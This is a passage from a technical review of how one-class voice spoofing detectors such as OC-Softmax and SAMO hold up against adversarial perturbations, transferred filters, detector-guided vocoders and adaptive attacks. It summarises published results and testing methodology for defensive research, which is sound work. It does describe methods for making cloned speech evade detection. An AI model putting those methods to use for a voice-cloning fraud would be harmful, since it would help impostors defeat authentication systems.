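The OC-Softmax loss depends on the scores of the training recordings and has no term for how fast the score changes between them. The score is a cosine, so it cannot exceed 1, but it can rise from 0.2 to 0.55 with an arbitrarily small change to the waveform.

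*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) measured the slopes of conventional networks trained on two-dimensional toy data. After 10,000 training steps, the steepest slope at a training point ranged from 27 to 1,421, depending on the shape of the data. Those networks had unbounded outputs, unlike a cosine score, so the figures do not apply to speech detectors, but they show how steep slopes can become when the loss does not limit them.

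Limiting each layer's weights may not be enough either. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of examples. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that $L$ can then grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if every weight matrix only rotates or reflects its input. Their proof starts from a batch in which some features are exact combinations of others, and a second batch with a tiny difference that breaks this dependence. Each normalisation step can enlarge that difference.

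The proof shows that such weights exist, not that training finds them. A detector in use also normally rescales by stored averages instead of by the current batch, but dividing by a stored standard deviation of 0.01 still multiplies every change in that feature by 100. In experiments on three image datasets, Soleymani and colleagues found that noise that added new directions to an image reduced accuracy much more than the same level of noise within its existing directions.

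Cosine scoring is another reason the score can change steeply. The detector divides the network's output vector $z$ by its length before comparing it with the centre. A small change of size $h$ perpendicular to $z$ therefore turns it by about $h/\|z\|$ radians. If $h$ is 0.01, a vector of length 10 turns by about 0.06 degrees and a vector of length 0.1 turns by almost 6 degrees. OC-Softmax uses only the direction of $z$, so its loss does not penalise short vectors.

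*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for an image similarity score with a guarantee. Its encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction, and the paper proves that the cosine score then changes by no more than the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, provided the embedding has a length of at least 1 before normalisation. The system shifts the embeddings to lengthen them and gives no answer for any that remain too short, although none did on the test set. The guarantee corresponds to the second row of the table above, where the perturbation is 31 decibels below the speech.

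### Imitating a real recording

An attacker can also ignore the score and copy the embedding of a particular real recording. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the recording to imitate, the task is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one so that an image classifier's embedding of it resembled the other's, changing no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. The alterations were hard to see, so the distance between two embeddings was a poor guide to how different the images were. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network assigned the altered photograph to the other photograph's class 95 times. In a test of more than 20,000 pairs with a limit of 5 levels, the attack reduced the distance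 between the embeddings by at least a fifth in 99.9% of cases.

Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered photographs had unusual embeddings. They compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered photograph with those of the photograph it imitated. All three were the same in 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network. When they fitted a Gaussian model to the surrounding embeddings, the altered photographs also looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors flag inputs that are irregular in these ways. The experiment used ordinary classifiers, so it does not measure how often a one-class speech detector would fail, but it shows that a change too small to see can be enough to pass a test of typicality.

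The method requires access to the encoder, but not knowledge of the centre, the boundary or the threshold. That could matter for detectors built on a frozen public encoder such as WavLM, because anyone can download it. Tightening the accepted region would offer little protection if the altered fake ended up beside a real recording well inside it. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalises the method to any target vector, so an attacker who knows the centre can aim directly at it.

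Using several centres instead of one has two opposing effects, so the number of centres alone does not determine which detector is harder to evade. A detector such as SAMO scores a recording by its nearest centre, so the accepted region is a set of caps on the sphere instead of a single cap. If the embeddings stay the same, adding a centre can raise a fake's score but never lower it. Suppose a fake has a cosine of 0.2 to one centre and 0.35 to a new one. At a threshold of 0.55, the new centre shrinks the gap between the fake's score and the threshold from 0.35 to 0.20. But Ding and colleagues introduced separate centres so that the detector would not have to accept the space between groups of speakers. If each group becomes tighter, the operator may be able to raise the threshold. Raising it to 0.70 would restore the gap to 0.35.

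If SAMO uses the claimed speaker's own recordings instead, the attacker cannot choose the easiest of 20 centres. But someone who has cloned that person's voice probably has a genuine recording of it and can use it as the target.

### Attacks on systems with the same scoring rule

Speaker verification is the most similar task that has been tested extensively. A verification system compares the embedding of a new recording with that of an enrolled speaker, often using the cosine between them as its score. The accepted region is again a cap on a sphere, centred on the enrolled speaker's voice. However, the system is trained to separate speakers from one another rather than real speech from fake.

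In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked four such networks with recordings of the wrong speaker, each about four seconds long. On unaltered speech from the same collection, the networks had EERs between 0.95% and 1.45%. The white-box attack used projected gradient descent with at most 20 steps and a budget of 0.01 per sample, and it succeeded in every trial on all four networks.

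That budget is fairly large. Changing every sample by the full 0.01 gives a perturbation with a norm of about 2.5 over four seconds, and a signal-to-noise ratio of only 14 decibels for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. By the Lipschitz bound, crossing a gap of 0.35 at that budget requires an $L$ of only 0.14. The attack stopped as soon as the system accepted the recording, so many perturbations may have been smaller, but the success rate does not measure their size.

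An older experiment suggests that much smaller perturbations can suffice. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021), attacks raised a verification system's EER from 2.88% to over 70%. The perturbation budgets ran from 5 to 20, apparently in steps of 16-bit audio, which would make the largest about 0.0006 on a scale from −1 to 1. The EER could exceed 50% because the attacker altered both kinds of trial, pushing impostors above the threshold and genuine speakers below it, so it is not the share of impostors who got in.

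Attacks without access to the target were less reliable. Wang, Lei and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and tried them on another, where they succeeded between 11.2% and 78.2% of the time. Perturbations computed on three networks together did better on the fourth, succeeding 66.7% of the time against a ResNet, 70.3% against ECAPA-TDNN and 88.9% against RawNet3. Using several substitute networks can evidently make up for some of the disadvantage of not having the target's weights.

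Attacks on image detectors test one-class training itself. Deep SVDD, a one-class detector, trains a network to map normal images close to a centre and scores new images by their distance from it. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, attacked Deep SVDD and several other detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They treated each class in turn as normal and the rest as anomalies, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels.

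The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal image. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower score means the detector ranks the two the wrong way round more often than not. Deep SVDD fell from 64.8% to 31.7% under projected gradient descent and to 16.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard combination of attacks. The attacks altered normal images as well as anomalies, so these drops are larger than an attacker could achieve by altering anomalies alone.

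The most informative comparison in that work changed the encoder but kept the same scoring rule, which added up the distances from a new image to its nearest normal images. With an ordinary pretrained encoder, AUROC fell from 93.9% to 0.0%, meaning that every perturbed anomaly looked more normal than every perturbed normal image. With an adversarially trained encoder, it fell from 89.7% to 60.6% under the stronger attack. Replacing the nearest-neighbour rule with a Gaussian mixture gave almost the same results, 0.0% with the ordinary encoder and 60.3% with the adversarially trained one. The resistance in these tests therefore came from the encoder, not from scoring by closeness to normal data.

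### What one-class learning can still offer

Two-class detectors also have steep scores, so none of this makes one-class learning worse. A small accepted region may even protect against attackers who know little about the detector, because they have to place an embedding precisely. Sabour and colleagues found some support for this among image classifiers. When they tested their altered photographs on other networks, an average of 54% were misclassified, but usually not into the class of the photograph they imitated. Attacks that only displace an embedding seem to transfer more easily than attacks that move it to a chosen place, and a one-class detector rejects most embeddings that are only displaced.

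*Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) showed that a compact region can make evasion harder, and how an attacker can remove this benefit. It compared two ways of classifying images with the same network: ordinary Softmax, and Openmax, which represents each class by its average embedding and can label an image "unknown" if it is too far from every average. Attacks using a target suited to Softmax reached the intended class in at least 99% of attempts on Softmax, but in only 64.5% to 91.0% on Openmax, depending on the image. When the attack instead targeted the average embeddings that Openmax uses, its success rate rose to between 94.7% and 100%. The visible quality of the altered images was then about the same for both methods. The test used only twelve starting images, though each had about a thousand target classes.

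One-class detectors may also discard more of an attacker's changes. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) argue in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that a classifier for many classes must preserve a lot of information, while a one-class detector needs only the information that describes the normal class. They used autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct an image and flag it when the reconstruction is poor. Their method, PrincipaLS, restricts the compressed version to a few patterns learned from normal images. If the normal class is the digit 8, a perturbed 3 should still be reconstructed to look like an 8, and the large reconstruction error should cause the detector to flag it. They combined this with adversarial training, so the compression may not account for all the resistance to attacks.

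The strongest reply is to measure distance in the input itself. Béthune and colleagues trained a one-class network to output the signed distance, in pixel space, from an image to the edge of the normal data. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the score cannot change by more than the norm of the perturbation. An anomaly far from the edge therefore needs a larger perturbation to disguise it than one close to the edge, as in the compactness argument. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network had an AUROC of 95.5%. Its AUROC was guaranteed to stay at or above 89.9% against any perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.06, and 57.5% at a norm of 0.28.

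Mirzaei and colleagues tested both of these designs alongside their own. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with AutoAttack as the attack:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 64.8 | 16.6 | 94.8 | 15.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary encoder | 93.9 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| PrincipaLS | 57.7 | 29.6 | 97.3 | 77.3 |
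| Signed distance | 57.1 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 66.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, adversarially trained encoder | 89.7 | 60.6 | 99.0 | 95.2 |

On handwritten digits, PrincipaLS and the signed-distance network kept far more of their accuracy under attack than Deep SVDD. On photographs, they were barely better than guessing before any attack and fell well below 50% under attack. Against projected gradient descent alone, the signed-distance network scored 31.3% on CIFAR-10 and Deep SVDD scored 31.7%. Béthune and colleagues found a clear advantage over Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, but they limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so the results do not contradict each other.

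A one-class detector can also be added to a speaker verification system to detect adversarial perturbations. Wang, Lei and colleagues trained one on unaltered speech alone and used it to find recordings made to fool speaker verification. It had an EER of 11.2%, about 26 percentage points lower than a conventional one-class design. However, the attacks targeted only the verification networks, and an attacker who knew about the extra detector could try to fool both.

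Applying the signed-distance approach to speech would require a distance that reflects whether a voice is real. Béthune and colleagues found that their network barely exceeded 55% at telling cats from dogs, and they suspect that pixel distance is a poor measure for complex images. Waveform distance has a similar weakness. It can be large for inaudible changes, such as reversing the waveform's sign, while a good fake may differ from real speech only in faint details. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give very different scores to two nearly identical waveforms, even if one is fake.

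## What attacks on voice spoofing detectors have shown

Most published attacks on spoofing detectors target two-class systems. But two studies tested a one-class and a two-class detector with the same network design, so their results give some idea of how much the loss function matters.

### OC-Softmax under noise and transferred perturbations

*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) tested 13 detectors trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data. Two of them share the same features and network, but one uses the one-class OC-Softmax loss and the other uses the two-class AM-Softmax loss.

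Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand recordings from the evaluation set and kept 474 high-quality fakes from 48 speakers and 13 generators. They first added plain noise to these fakes. They then computed perturbations on a substitute detector, a light convolutional neural network (LCNN), and tested the other detectors on the altered recordings. The table shows the percentage of fakes that each detector accepted.

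| Change to the fakes | Budget per sample | OC-Softmax | AM-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.32 | 3.59 |
| Noise | 0.0005 | 7.17 | 8.44 |
| Noise | 0.0035 | 20.25 | 15.19 |
| Transferred gradient attack, five steps | 0.0005 | 18.14 | 15.61 |
| Transferred gradient attack, five steps | 0.0035 | 44.51 | 26.79 |
| Transferred gradient attack, five steps | 0.0055 | 54.85 | 31.86 |

OC-Softmax accepted fewer fakes than AM-Softmax when they were unaltered or had only the faintest noise added, but it accepted more under louder noise and nearly all the transferred perturbations. At the largest perturbation budget, it accepted 260 of the 474 fakes, while AM-Softmax accepted 151. A perturbation that uses this whole budget is about 19 decibels quieter than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, so a listener could probably hear it.

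The effect of plain noise is surprising, because a random change to an embedding should hardly raise the score of a fake whose embedding is at a right angle to the centre. Noise in the waveform must therefore move the embeddings in a non-random direction. A likely reason, noted by Kassis and Hengartner, is that microphones add some noise to real speech while speech generators usually produce clean audio, so a detector may learn to treat noise as a sign of a living speaker.

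At a budget of 0.0035, the transferred perturbations raised OC-Softmax's acceptance rate by 24 percentage points more than noise did, and AM-Softmax's by 12 points more. Part of this difference may be because the perturbations were louder than the noise, since a gradient attack usually changes most audio samples by nearly the full budget and noise may not.

The ranking fits the geometry of the two losses, since a fake's embedding has to rotate through a smaller angle to reach the threshold under OC-Softmax than under the other loss. But Kassis and Hengartner did not measure any angles, and the two detectors may differ for other reasons, such as where their thresholds lie.

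Their own attack uses signal processing instead of gradients to remove common traces of synthesis, and it raised acceptance to 58.02% for OC-Softmax and 51.27% for AM-Softmax. On ordinary phone audio from the ASVspoof 2021 data, OC-Softmax, the one-class loss, did slightly better, with an EER of 18.23% compared with 19.93% for AM-Softmax.

### SAMO and AASIST after simple edits

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, tested SAMO and AASIST with the weights released by each detector's developers. SAMO, the detector with several speaker centres, has the same network as AASIST. Wu and colleagues edited only the fakes in the 2019 evaluation set and kept each detector's threshold at the value that gave its EER on unedited recordings. The table gives false acceptance rates in per cent.

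| Change to the fakes | AASIST | SAMO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Moderate cut in volume | 1.49 | 3.11 |
| Large cut in volume | 9.12 | 7.67 |
| White noise, strongest level | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Straight-line fade | 9.63 | 17.65 |
| Fade that worked best against both | 31.22 | 28.24 |

SAMO accepted fewer fakes than AASIST after the large cut in volume and after the most effective fade. It accepted more in the other 17 tests of volume, fading and noise, although the differences under noise were mostly well below one percentage point. SAMO's use of several centres for real speech therefore did not generally protect it against these edits.

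Volume matters because both networks take raw samples as input. Turning a recording down changes every input value, even though the words and the voice stay the same. A detector could avoid this weakness by first bringing all recordings to the same loudness, but a fade would still change the relative loudness of different parts.

Noise usually made both detectors accept fewer fakes, whereas it made the OC-Softmax detector accept more. In Kassis and Hengartner's tests, noise also had little effect on AASIST. It raised the smaller version's false acceptance rate from 2.32% to at most 2.53% and did not raise the full version's. The network and the form of its input seem to affect how a detector responds to noise more than the choice between a one-class and a two-class loss does. A detector that accepts few noisy fakes may also reject noisy real speech, but Wu and colleagues' test does not measure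 this because they left the real recordings unedited.

### What contrastive training changed

Wu and colleagues then used contrastive learning to train their own detector, CLAD, to tolerate such edits. The network receives two differently edited copies of a recording and learns to give them embeddings that point in similar directions, while embeddings of different recordings move apart.

A second loss gathers real speech around the origin of the embedding space. If $q_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th recording, its cost is

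$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}9\,\|q_i\|_2 & \text{for bona fide speech,}\\ \max(4-\|q_i\|_2,\,0) & \text{for spoofed speech.}\end{cases}$$

The training loss for real speech falls as its embedding gets shorter. The loss for a fake is zero once its embedding is at least 4 long, so fakes can lie in any direction from the origin. This resembles one-class training with the centre at the origin. However, the final detector adds a linear classifier trained on both real and fake speech, which draws a flat boundary instead of accepting everything within a certain distance of the origin.

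Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the AASIST network on edited recordings to separate the effects of the two losses. The table again gives false acceptance rates in per cent and uses the fade that worked best against AASIST and SAMO.

| Training | Unedited | Moderate cut in volume | Strongest white noise | Fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings alone | 3.02 | 4.80 | 0.12 | 11.47 |
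| With real speech gathered at the origin | 2.00 | 13.87 | 6.63 | 4.43 |
| With contrastive learning | 4.36 | 1.09 | 2.52 | 1.95 |
| With both (CLAD) | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Training the network to cluster real speech tightly helped with unedited fakes and fakes with a fade, but it made the network accept far more fakes after a change in volume or added noise. When the network also learned to keep edited copies of a recording together, clustering real speech reduced false acceptances in all four conditions. This is probably the most direct evidence on compactness in speech detection, and it suggests that a compact region helps against an edit only if the encoder is stable under that edit.

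CLAD accepted at most 1.63% of fakes after any single edit in the main test. Its training included the same kinds of edit, though, and its high EER on In-the-Wild shows that this stability did not extend to new generators.

The comparisons of OC-Softmax with AM-Softmax and of SAMO with AASIST each use one trained version of each detector and fakes from a single dataset. Retraining the same network can change its error rate noticeably. The AASIST model tested was its developers' best, with an EER of 0.83%. Their average over several runs was 1.13%, slightly worse than the SAMO model's 1.09%. Small differences in the SAMO table may therefore be due to chance. The 23-point gap between OC-Softmax and AM-Softmax is too large to come from the choice of 474 recordings, but retraining could still change it.

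### White-box attacks

Neither comparison includes a white-box attack on the one-class score. A search of arXiv preprints posted since 2024 for OC-Softmax and since 2025 for SAMO found no white-box or adaptive attack on either detector. The search did not cover older papers, work published elsewhere, or other detectors built around a centre, such as adaptive centroid shift. Such attacks may exist, but the evidence here comes from two-class detectors.

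The closest test predates OC-Softmax. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked three two-class detectors whose score was the cosine between an embedding and a learned bona fide direction. OC-Softmax uses the same kind of score but a different training loss. Two of the detectors were LCNNs trained with an angular margin between the classes, and the third, SENet12, used ordinary Softmax.

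Projected gradient descent had the following effect on the detectors' EERs, in per cent:

| Detector | Unaltered | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCNN, 10 million parameters | 3.88 | 6.26 | 54.38 | 93.12 |
| Small LCNN, 0.5 million parameters | 6.23 | 17.42 | 73.65 | 89.85 |
| SENet12, 0.5 million parameters | 6.08 | 13.90 | 62.68 | 87.22 |

An EER above 50% means the detector usually ranked fakes as more genuine than real speech. The large network resisted the attack better at small attack budgets but had the highest EER at the largest one. An angular margin and a cosine score evidently did not prevent the attack, which is a reason to doubt that they would in OC-Softmax.

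These budgets limit changes to the logarithm of the spectrum, so they cannot be compared with budgets for waveform samples. Liu and colleagues turned the altered spectra back into sound and played 50 pairs of original and altered recordings to five listeners. The listeners matched a reference recording to the right member of the pair 48.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For this small panel, the changes were therefore hard to hear even at the largest budget.

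Later attacks were also designed to preserve the cloned voice, since an attacker may have to pass speaker verification as well as the spoofing detector. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes ABTN, which trains a network to produce perturbations that fool the detector without hiding the speaker's identity. ABTN raised EERs on the 2019 data by 27 to 51 percentage points.

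### A filter for each speech generator

A perturbation computed for one recording usually has to be recomputed for the next, which is impractical during a live call. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) instead computed one filter for each speech generator and applied it to all of that generator's output. They computed the filters on half of the fake recordings in the 2019 evaluation set and tested them on the other half.

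The length of the filter, rather than a per-sample budget, limits how much the attack can change the sound. Longer filters added audible reverberation. Panariello and colleagues tested seven lengths on three two-class detectors. The table gives the highest EER, in per cent, for each combination.

| Filter computed on | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
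| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

These EERs are much lower than those Liu and colleagues reported, but the attack is more restricted, since one filter has to work on many recordings. The transfer figures are somewhat optimistic for the attacker, because they assume the best filter length for each target. An attacker who chose the length that worked best on AASIST would have raised RawNet2's EER to only 11.18% and lowered the wav2vec detector's to 0.19%.

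Some filters made fakes easier to catch. AASIST's EER was 0.71% without a filter and at most 0.23% with filters computed on the wav2vec detector. Removing the traces one detector relies on can add traces that another recognises.

*Malacopula* (2024) shows a similar conflict between fooling speaker verification and evading spoofing detection. Its filters helped fakes pass speaker verification, raising error rates in all three systems tested. But the filtered fakes were easy to detect as spoofed, and they sounded worse. Their most common listening scores fell between 1 and 2, compared with about 3 and 4 for unfiltered fakes.

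According to Wang and colleagues, ASVspoof 5 was the first edition of the challenge to include adversarial attacks. Its overall error rates combine these attacks with ordinary fakes, so the EERs that Li and colleagues obtained with OC-Softmax and SAMO are weak evidence of how well those methods resist perturbations. The attacks were also fixed parts of the dataset, so they tested whether attacks transfer to each team's system, not how it handles attacks tuned to it.

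### Learned attacks and a large benchmark

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce data and another to tell that data from real examples. Attackers can train the first network to alter fakes, and then do not need a separate optimisation for each recording. Rabhi, Bakiras and Di Pietro (2024) tried this against Deep4SNet, which is not a one-class detector.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to five end-to-end detectors, none described as one-class. They trained the generator against several substitute detectors at once. During training, they used a speech transcription model to keep the words intact instead of setting a fixed budget.

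On the 2019 data, accuracy fell from 98% to 26% when the attacker had full access to the detector, from 92% to 54% when the attacker knew the architecture but not the weights, and from 94% to 84% when the attacker knew neither. The attack was more effective on some other datasets, reducing accuracy from 91% to 46% on In-the-Wild and from 94% to 67% on WaveFake, a collection of synthetic speech.

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, a benchmark of gradient attacks, includes CQTNet, a detector that uses one-class learning. The benchmark covers twelve detectors and five datasets. Six detectors read raw audio, and the other six, including CQTNet, read spectrograms. The table gives the average AUROC of the raw-audio detectors.

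| Attack | AUROC of raw-audio detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35% |
| Projected gradient descent | 9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 51% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary | 55% |

The budgets for projected gradient descent ranged from 0.003 to 0.06 per sample. A perturbation that uses the full 0.06 is louder than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. The 9% average therefore does not show that quiet perturbations were enough.

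The results for CQTNet are not usable. The benchmark lists an AUROC and an EER for each of four attacks on five datasets, and all 40 of CQTNet's figures are within one percentage point of the corresponding average for the spectrogram group, so they are very unlikely to be separate measurements.

Other figures for the spectrogram detectors are mathematically impossible. If the EER is $e$, the detector catches a share $1-e$ of the fakes while wrongly rejecting a share $e$ of real speech. It catches at least as many fakes at every stricter threshold, so

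$$\text{AUROC}\ge(1-e)^2.$$

An EER of 24% therefore requires an AUROC of at least 57.8%, but the benchmark reports an AUROC of 52% with that EER for one spectrogram detector under the fast gradient sign method. CQTNet's results after pitch shifting have the same problem. They include an AUROC of 54% with an EER of 22%, which requires an AUROC of at least 60.8%. The benchmark thus does not reliably measure how a one-class detector responds to gradient attacks or ordinary edits.

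### Fakes built to evade detection

Some recent attacks change how the fake speech is made instead of perturbing it afterwards. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* tests three two-class detectors against a vocoder trained to fool one or two of them, with the original vocoder as the baseline. The table gives EERs in per cent.

| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
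|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.80 | 3.40 | 0.85 |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.05 | 38.33 | 21.09 |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.87 | 43.31 | 23.26 |

The attack transferred well to AASIST, which was not used to train the vocoder. Speech quality also improved. The Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far a set of recordings is from real speech, fell from 31.25 for the original vocoder to 17.81 for the one trained against two detectors.

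However, all three detectors had learned to recognise fakes from one speech system with the original vocoder. Any further training of the vocoder might have made its output less like those fakes. The experiment did not include a control vocoder given the same extra training without detector feedback, so it does not separate the effect of targeting a detector from the effect of changing the vocoder.

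An attacker can also search for fakes that a detector already misses. *FoeGlass* (2026) does this with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. This improved attack success over unguided speech generation by up to 34% against RawNet2, 27% against AASIST and 27.2% against a newer detector, DF_Arena_1B. The search requires repeated queries, so limiting them would make it harder.

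Müller and colleagues used software to search for edits that work against Resemble AI's detector. The software can also use reinforcement learning to find longer combinations of edits. Neither study tests whether a one-class detector would have fewer such weaknesses.

### Self-supervised encoders and older front ends

Detectors with a self-supervised encoder often withstand attacks better than detectors that use hand-designed features or process the waveform from scratch. In Panariello and colleagues' tests, filters computed on the other two detectors raised the wav2vec detector's EER to at most 3.63%. Filters computed on the wav2vec detector itself raised it to 12.30%, slightly below AASIST's 13.87%. The encoder seems mainly to have hindered the transfer of attacks from other detectors, at least with this kind of attack.

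The wav2vec detector gave more protection when the fake also had to pass speaker verification. With filters computed on each detector, the combined system's EER rose from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the wav2vec detector. Panariello and colleagues suspect that fooling the wav2vec detector takes so much distortion that the result no longer resembles the target speaker.

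Kassis and Hengartner also tested a wav2vec detector. Their signal-processing attack raised its acceptance of the 474 fakes from 1.89% to 11.6%. That was the lowest rate among their 14 detectors, but RawGAT-ST, which has no self-supervised encoder, was close at 12.03%. The wav2vec detector was also trained on noisy recordings, so the encoder may not fully explain its low rate. Over a real phone connection, its acceptance rate rose from 1.52% to 6.03%.

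These encoders may seem strong partly because the attacks on them were weak. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of synthetic singing, most of which use encoders trained on speech and then trained further on singing. They argue that an ordinary attack changes the recording in the direction to which the substitute detector is most sensitive. That direction often depends on the substitute's further training, so the perturbation gets the recording past the substitute without making it look real to other detectors.

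The attack keeps the recording close to its original embedding in the public encoder, which represents natural features of the singing, and pushes it away from its original embedding in the substitute detector, which represents traces of synthesis. It also takes detours from the most direct path. Compared with earlier attacks, it improved success by 13% on similar data, 10% on different data and 36% across tasks.

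Liao and colleagues measure closeness by cosine, as OC-Softmax does, but they do not say that the detectors they name are one-class. Their results still suggest that a one-class detector with a public encoder needs testing against attacks that use that encoder, as well as against perturbations copied from another detector.

### Why transfer results disagree

Transferred perturbations have almost no effect in some studies and defeat most detectors in others. In Kassis and Hengartner's results, the effect depends heavily on the target detector, even with the same fakes and substitute. The table gives each detector's highest acceptance rate (%) under noise and under transferred perturbations.

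| Detector | Unaltered | Noise | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, same design as the substitute | 3.16 | 9.49 | 70.46 |
| OC-Softmax | 2.32 | 20.25 | 54.85 |
| DARTS | 4.01 | 20.46 | 23.42 |
| SSNet | 2.74 | 18.14 | 17.93 |
| Res2Net | 2.95 | 6.54 | 8.86 |
| AASIST | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Attacks transfer better between detectors with similar architectures. The LCNN accepted far more altered fakes than any other detector, even though it and the substitute were trained on different speakers. Liu and colleagues had also found that perturbations from their large LCNN worked better on the small LCNN than on SENet12. Perturbations from the large network also transferred better than those from the small ones.

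Kassis and Hengartner conclude that transfer mainly works on detectors that also fail under noise, and that nobody should deploy such detectors. The results for AASIST and SSNet support this, because transferred perturbations affected them no more than noise did. But transferred perturbations more than doubled acceptance for OC-Softmax and barely raised it for DARTS, although the two were about equally weak against noise. Weakness against noise therefore doesn't fully explain why transfer works. A transfer test should still include noise of equal loudness, because otherwise researchers may attribute errors to the gradient that any noise would cause.

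Training data matter too. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) points out that earlier studies trained the substitute and the target on the same dataset, so their errors were likely to overlap. To try to avoid this, Kassis and Hengartner trained their substitute on the development part of the 2019 data. However, the training and development parts contain fakes from the same six generators, so the substitute and the targets still learned to recognise many of the same traces.

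This problem is worse in the vocoder experiment because its detectors were trained on fakes from one speech system. However, shared data do not guarantee that an attack will succeed, as the weak transfer attack on TruMix showed.

More optimisation can fit a perturbation too closely to the substitute. When Kassis and Hengartner increased the number of gradient steps from 5 to 15 at a budget of 0.0015, the LCNN's acceptance rate rose from 30.80% to 55.91%, but OC-Softmax's rose only from 30.38% to 36.50%. A larger budget can also reduce acceptance. Res2Net accepted 8.86% of the altered fakes at a budget of 0.0005 and none at 0.0055.

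Results also depend on the measure, and an EER may not show how a detector performs at a fixed threshold. Against the vocoder trained on two detectors, RawNet2 had an EER of 43.87%, but at its own threshold it caught only 7.3% of the fakes while accepting 94.6% of real speech. Accuracy, which Farooq and colleagues report, changes with the proportion of fakes in the test set. The share of fakes accepted at a fixed threshold is closer to what an attacker would experience, but a fair comparison also requires the share of real speech rejected at that threshold.

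## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers who propose a defence often test it with existing attacks designed for undefended systems. If those attacks fail, there may be no small perturbation that fools the detector, or the attacks may have failed to find one. An adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works, helps to distinguish between these two cases.

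### Hidden gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated" gradients, meaning that perturbations that fooled the classifier still existed, but an attacker could no longer find them by following the gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and their results held up.

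A defence can hide the gradient in three ways. First, it can include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every audio sample to a coarser scale. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero, although a slightly larger change would still alter the detector's input. Second, it can add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one random draw is wrong for the next. Third, it can pass the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient nearly vanishes or becomes enormous.

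For rounding, the attacker computes the score normally but pretends that the rounding step $q$ has a slope of 1 when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x s(q(x))\approx\nabla_u s(u)\big|_{u=q(x)}.$$

This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no useful slope with a similar one that does. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ random versions $t_i$ of the processing, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

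$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(t(x))\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x s(t_i(x)).$$

One of the nine papers proposed cleaning images with transformations such as JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. The best of these kept accuracy above 60% under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with the two methods above.

They also list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

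- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

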